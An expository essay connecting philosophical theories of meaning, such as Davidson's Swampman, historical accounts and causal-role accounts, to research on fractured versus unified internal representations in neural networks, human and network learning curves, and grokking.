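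Donald Davidson tested historical views of meaning with a thought experiment in his 1987 essay *Knowing One's Own Mind*. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and destroys Davidson, who is standing nearby. By coincidence, the tree's molecules rearrange into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, called Swampman, leaves the swamp, greets Davidson's friends, goes to Davidson's house and seems to write philosophy there. Davidson concluded that Swampman doesn't mean anything by "house", because he never learned the word, and that he can't recognize friends he has never met. Millikan's theory implies the same, because nothing has selected Swampman's states for anything.

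An exact copy of a trained network, made in the ordinary way, has a history that Swampman lacks. It has its weights because the original had them, and people usually copy a network because it works. Millikan treats copying as a kind of reproduction, through which functions pass from one generation to the next, much as they do with hearts. The counterpart of Swampman would be a file that a random number generator happened to fill with the same weights.

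| File | Why it has these weights | What it outputs | Does its "dog" state mean *dog* on a historical theory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Training adjusted them | The same in all three cases | Yes, if training stabilized a response to dogs |
| Ordinary copy | Someone copied the original | The same | Yes, by inheritance |
| Chance duplicate | Coincidence | The same | No, at least at first |

Nobody will come across the chance duplicate, since even for a toy network with ten 8-bit weights, the generator would need about 10²⁴ attempts on average. But the case shows how the two claims about history differ. The three files are identical, so no experiment on them could tell them apart, yet under the constitutive claim, one of them counts as different. Under the evidential claim, the duplicate is as good as the original, because once we know that the weights are the same, everything we have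 found out about one network applies to the other. History is useful evidence only because we usually can't work out from the weights what a network will do.

The table includes "at first" because, on a theory like Shea's, Swampman could acquire meaningful states once he began to learn from his successes and failures. A network with fixed weights doesn't learn while it is being used, but if people found the chance duplicate and kept it because it recognized dogs, that would arguably be a form of selection too.

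### Meaning as present causal role

Philosophers who think a state's meaning depends on what it currently does reject Davidson's verdict. Swampman's state for "house" leads him to the house, makes him expect a roof and a kitchen, and combines with his other states just as Davidson's did. We would predict his behavior by assuming he has Davidson's beliefs. Similarly, a heart formed by chance in the same swamp would pump if a surgeon transplanted it. Robert Cummins argued in 1975 that a part's function is what it contributes to the abilities of the larger system, and on that view the heart's function doesn't depend on where it came from.

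Millikan answers that a theory of representation doesn't have to fit our intuitions about imaginary cases. It should describe what actual representations have in common, as chemistry does for water. This is a fair defense, but it leaves the theory with little reason to deny that actual machines have representations, because every network anyone uses has a history of training or copying.

The two views differ more usefully in how they explain mistakes. Suppose a network labels some wolves as dogs. Someone who relies on present causal role has to explain why this is an error rather than correct use of a concept that covers dogs and some wolves. They could point to a larger system that tends to correct such answers. A historical theorist can say that training penalized the network for calling wolves dogs. But if the people who labeled the photographs had made the same mistake, training would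 have rewarded it, and the historical theorist would have to look further back, perhaps to what those people were trying to label. So history helps determine what counts as an error, but it isn't always enough on its own.

### Networks that each draw one picture

Someone who rejects the constitutive claim can still expect systems with different histories to behave differently when something changes. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, using networks that each draw a single picture.

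The network takes a pixel's horizontal coordinate *x*, vertical coordinate *y* and distance from the center, along with a constant, and outputs the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Running it on all 65,536 positions in a 256 × 256 grid draws the whole picture. Researchers can also plot a hidden unit's activation at every position to see everything the unit does, which is impossible for a large language model.

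Visitors to a website called Picbreeder bred some of these networks, much as people breed dogs:

1. The site displayed 15 pictures, each drawn by a different small network.
2. A visitor chose one or more of them.
3. An evolutionary algorithm called NEAT made random changes to the chosen networks. It could alter weights, add units or connections, and combine two networks.
4. The visitor chose again from the new pictures, and could publish one for other people to continue from.

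A picture of a skull evolved without anyone setting a target. Its ancestors became symmetrical early on and acquired something like eyes and a mouth before they looked like a skull.

Kumar and colleagues rewrote the bred skull network as a standard layered network that computes the same function. They then took a second network with the same layers and activation functions but random weights, and trained it by gradient descent for 100,000 steps to reproduce every pixel of the skull. They did the same with a butterfly and an apple. The trained networks drew almost exactly the same pictures as the bred ones.

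The two networks' hidden units are very different. In the bred skull network, symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate units correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The network has only 24 distinct patterns, which it passes from layer to layer. In the trained network, symmetry doesn't appear until the output. Before that, most units show irregular patches and fine stripes that look little like a skull.

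### What changing a single weight does

The researchers also varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture, which they call a weight sweep.

| Picture | Bred network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Skull | Some weights widen the mouth or make one eye wink | Changes distort the skull in ways with no obvious meaning |
| Butterfly | Changes keep the two wings alike | Changes often break the symmetry |
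| Apple | One weight swings the stem without altering the rest | A weight that alters the apple's size also alters the stem |

Kumar and colleagues selected these sweeps to show each network at its best while still being typical of it, and they published the complete set online.

They call the trained networks' representations *fractured* and *entangled*. A representation is fractured if the information behind one concept is split into disconnected pieces, and entangled if things that should be independent affect each other. The bred networks come closer to the ideal of a *unified* and *factored* representation, in which each regularity appears only once and independent features don't affect each other.

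Two tiny invented networks illustrate fracture. Network E computes *w*|*x*| with *w* = 1. Network F computes *a* × *r*(*x*) + *b* × *r*(−*x*) with *a* = *b* = 1, where *r* is the rectifier. Both output |*x*| for every *x*, so *x* and −*x* give the same output.

| | Output at *x* = −1 | Output at *x* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| E or F, unchanged | 1 | 1 |
| E with *w* = 2 | 2 | 2 |
| F with *a* = 2 | 1 | 2 |

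Network E has one weight for the slope on both sides, so its output stays symmetrical whatever value that weight takes. Network F is symmetrical only because two separate weights happen to be equal. In a fractured and entangled network, changing the weight *a* might also change the background color.

### Equal outputs, unequal states

The skull networks produce matching outputs but have different hidden states. The experiment therefore shows that matching outputs don't guarantee matching representations. It is not a counterexample to the sufficiency argument, which assumes that the final representations match.

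The hidden states might have differed only because the trained network used other coordinates, as network B does with the four animals. Kumar and colleagues replotted the trained network's activations along the directions in which they vary most, and the result was only slightly more orderly. They also changed weights along random directions, which doesn't favor any choice of coordinates, and the bred skull changed in more meaningful ways than the trained one. Networks with only rectifiers were also fractured. These checks make it unlikely that the networks differ only in their coordinates, but none of them fits a map between the two networks, so they don't measure how good a linear match would be at each layer.

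Another limit is that training covered every position on the grid. That left almost no new inputs to test, so the experiment can't show whether a fractured network would make more mistakes on them. It does show how the networks respond when their weights change.

That still matters, because learning changes weights. Suppose networks E and F both receive one new training example, with a target output of 2 at *x* = 1. A step of gradient descent that raises *w* to 1.5 in E raises *a* to 1.5 in F and leaves *b* unchanged. At *x* = −1, E now gives 1.5, while F still gives 1. The two networks agreed on every possible input before the step, so even a perfect match didn't determine what they would learn next.

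The sufficiency argument therefore holds only while the weights stay fixed. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the underlying problem more formally, noting that two representations can be equivalent on everything an observer sees and still disagree under interventions. It seems more reasonable to treat upstream computation as evidence about whether two systems will still agree after further learning than to treat it as part of the concept. The constitutive claim would have support if a concept included the way its owner would extend it, but two people who share the concept *wren* can draw different lessons from one unusual bird.

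### Whether breeding made the difference

Kumar and colleagues suspect that the path to a picture matters, and that an open-ended search finds basic regularities first and then builds on them. Lampinen and colleagues, studying easy and hard features, found that learning order does affect representations in other networks. But breeding and gradient descent differ in many other ways. The bred networks started small and grew, had sparse wiring, and were bred by people who probably liked symmetrical pictures. The three pictures were also notable successes from a collection of thousands, not a random sample.

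An earlier experiment helps separate these explanations. Woolley and Stanley (2011) used NEAT to evolve networks towards Picbreeder images as fixed targets, without people choosing which images to breed. The resulting networks had many more units and connections than the originals that people had bred. So NEAT by itself is probably not enough to avoid fractured networks, although a network's large size is only indirect evidence that it is fractured.

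Wiring seems to be part of the explanation. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the weights of 0 and 1 that encode a bred network's wiring, gave the other weights new random values, and trained the network by gradient descent (*Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*). With suitable settings, many of its units became symmetrical, though the network never became as orderly as the original. In another experiment, they repeatedly removed units that closely resembled others in the same layer. This cut a trained network from 5,477 weights to 343 and left clearer, more symmetrical patterns, which other methods of pruning to the same size did not do. The best number of layers also differed for each picture.

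The score is the share of the network's nonzero weights that one can disturb while a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, still recognizes the picture. A weight that does almost nothing would raise the score, so a high score is more direct evidence of robustness than of meaningful parts.

*Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, November 2026) reported that gradient descent can produce more orderly units after all. Its authors include Lehman and Stanley, two of the four researchers behind the skull experiment. They trained a second network alongside the one that draws the picture. The second network compresses the drawing network's hidden activations into only two or four numbers, then tries to reconstruct the activations from them. The drawing network is penalized when the reconstruction is poor, so training favors regular units. With this penalty, networks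 trained to draw the butterfly developed more symmetrical units. The method didn't work from every random start, and even the successful networks drew the butterfly's small body slightly less well.

This weakens the suggestion that good representations require open-ended breeding. It doesn't show that learning history is irrelevant, because a penalty during training is part of that history. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) replaced Picbreeder's human visitors with vision-language models. Its stated aim was to recreate the conditions of the original search, not the quality of the representations, so it doesn't settle how much human taste contributed.

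### Looking for fractures in large models

Kumar and colleagues worry that large language models are fractured too, and they cite some failures that suggest this. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three attempts, but each time it answered 10 for the total of 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. GPT-4 didn't make this mistake. In April 2025, GPT-4o could replace the first, third, fifth and seventh numbers in a list, but it failed all three times when asked to do the same with the words of a sentence.

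This is weak evidence about internal states. There were only three attempts at each task, and the tasks in the second pair differ in more than their subject. Replacing a word can make a sentence ungrammatical, a problem that doesn't arise when replacing a number in a list. GPT-4's success is no better evidence of a unified representation, because the skull experiment shows that a network can give the right outputs and still have a fractured representation.

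Sheppard and colleagues review newer evidence and find it mixed. Several groups have found orderly curved structures in language models' representations of counting, days of the week and colors. But a 2026 study found that GPT-5 followed instructions 18.3% less well after small changes to a prompt that kept its meaning the same. Sheppard and colleagues suggest that models may represent topics with plenty of training data in a unified way and rarer topics in a fractured way. They did not test this, and their experiments used only small networks.

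Finding units with clear meanings wouldn't settle the question either. If one unit responded only to adding pencils and another only to adding chickens, each would be easy to interpret, but the representation of addition would still be fractured.

### How people and networks learn new categories

Most studies compare people with networks only after both have finished learning. In *Comparing Supervised Learning Dynamics*, Huber, Mast and Wichmann (2024) compared how people and networks learn, keeping the conditions as similar as they could. Both had to classify computer-generated 3D objects they had never seen before into three families, which had been produced from a common ancestor by simulated evolution.

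1. In each of six rounds, the learner classified the same 36 training images and received the correct answers.
2. After each round, the learner classified 51 new images without feedback. These showed new views of familiar objects as well as new objects.
3. People saw each image for 0.3 seconds, followed by a noise pattern, which limited them mainly to quick recognition.
4. The six networks had already learned to classify ordinary photographs, as a rough substitute for an adult's experience. Each went through the training 20 times.

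Twelve people took part. The researchers excluded one who was above chance from the start and four who showed no clear learning, and analyzed the other seven.

| | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|
| People, last round | 79.0% | 75.4% |
| Three older networks, best round | 92.3% | 74.6% |
| Three newer networks, best round | 96.3% | 83.1% |

Guessing would be right a third of the time. On new images, people scored about 42 percentage points above that, the older networks 41 and the newer ones 50. Huber and colleagues conclude that the networks used the training images about as efficiently as people did. The result concerns only this last stage of learning, since the people and the networks both already had a great deal of experience. Leaving out the people who didn't learn also makes human learning look more efficient than it was across all twelve people.

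The curves had different shapes. Huber and colleagues define generalization lag as the average gap between accuracy on training images and accuracy on new ones. They count only rounds in which the learner was above chance and still improving on new images. If a learner scored 90% on training images and 70% on new ones in one round, then 95% and 80% in the next, its lag would be (0.20 + 0.15)/2 = 0.175.

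| Learner | Generalization lag |
|---|---|
| People | 0.002 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.048 |
| VGG-16 | 0.107 |
| AlexNet | 0.122 |
| ViT | 0.178 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.232 |
| EfficientNet | 0.256 |

People did almost equally well on familiar and new images throughout. The networks first learned the training images and only later applied what they had learned to new ones. Neither a network's size nor its accuracy on ordinary photographs predicted the length of this delay.

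Differences in memory may explain part of the gap. A network can easily memorize 36 images, while a person who glimpses each for 0.3 seconds probably can't. If a learner can't memorize the training images, its accuracy on new images has little room to lag behind its accuracy on those. Huber and colleagues also used only one set of objects and one learning rate. Since they measured accuracy and not internal states, their evidence for different representations is indirect. The older networks and the people ended up with nearly the same accuracy on new images, so different learning curves needn't lead to different results, at least by this measure.

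A more extreme lag, known as grokking, occurs when a network fits its training data long before it does well on new examples. Sheppard and colleagues trained a small transformer on half of the 9,312 division problems modulo 97. In one run it got at least 99% of the training problems right within 1,000 steps, but its accuracy on the other half stayed near zero for tens of thousands of steps and reached 99% only after about 79,000. Someone who tested only the training problems at steps 1,000 and 79,000 would have seen almost no difference.

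The penalty for irregular activity shortened this delay, and did so most when applied to the transformer's attention weights. The researchers tried it with and without weight decay, a common technique that pulls weights towards zero during training.

| Training method | Median steps to 99% on unseen problems | Runs that reached 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay only | 98,000 | 8 of 8 |
| Weight decay and penalty | 8,000 | 8 of 8 |
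| Neither | 1,255,000 | 8 of 8 |
| Penalty only | 11,000 | 6 of 8 |

This is better evidence than the butterfly that regular internal patterns and success on new cases occur together, because here there were unseen problems to test. But the speedup varied a good deal depending on which part of the network the penalty applied to, and the researchers found the settings by trial and error. The step counts also leave out the computation used to train the second network.
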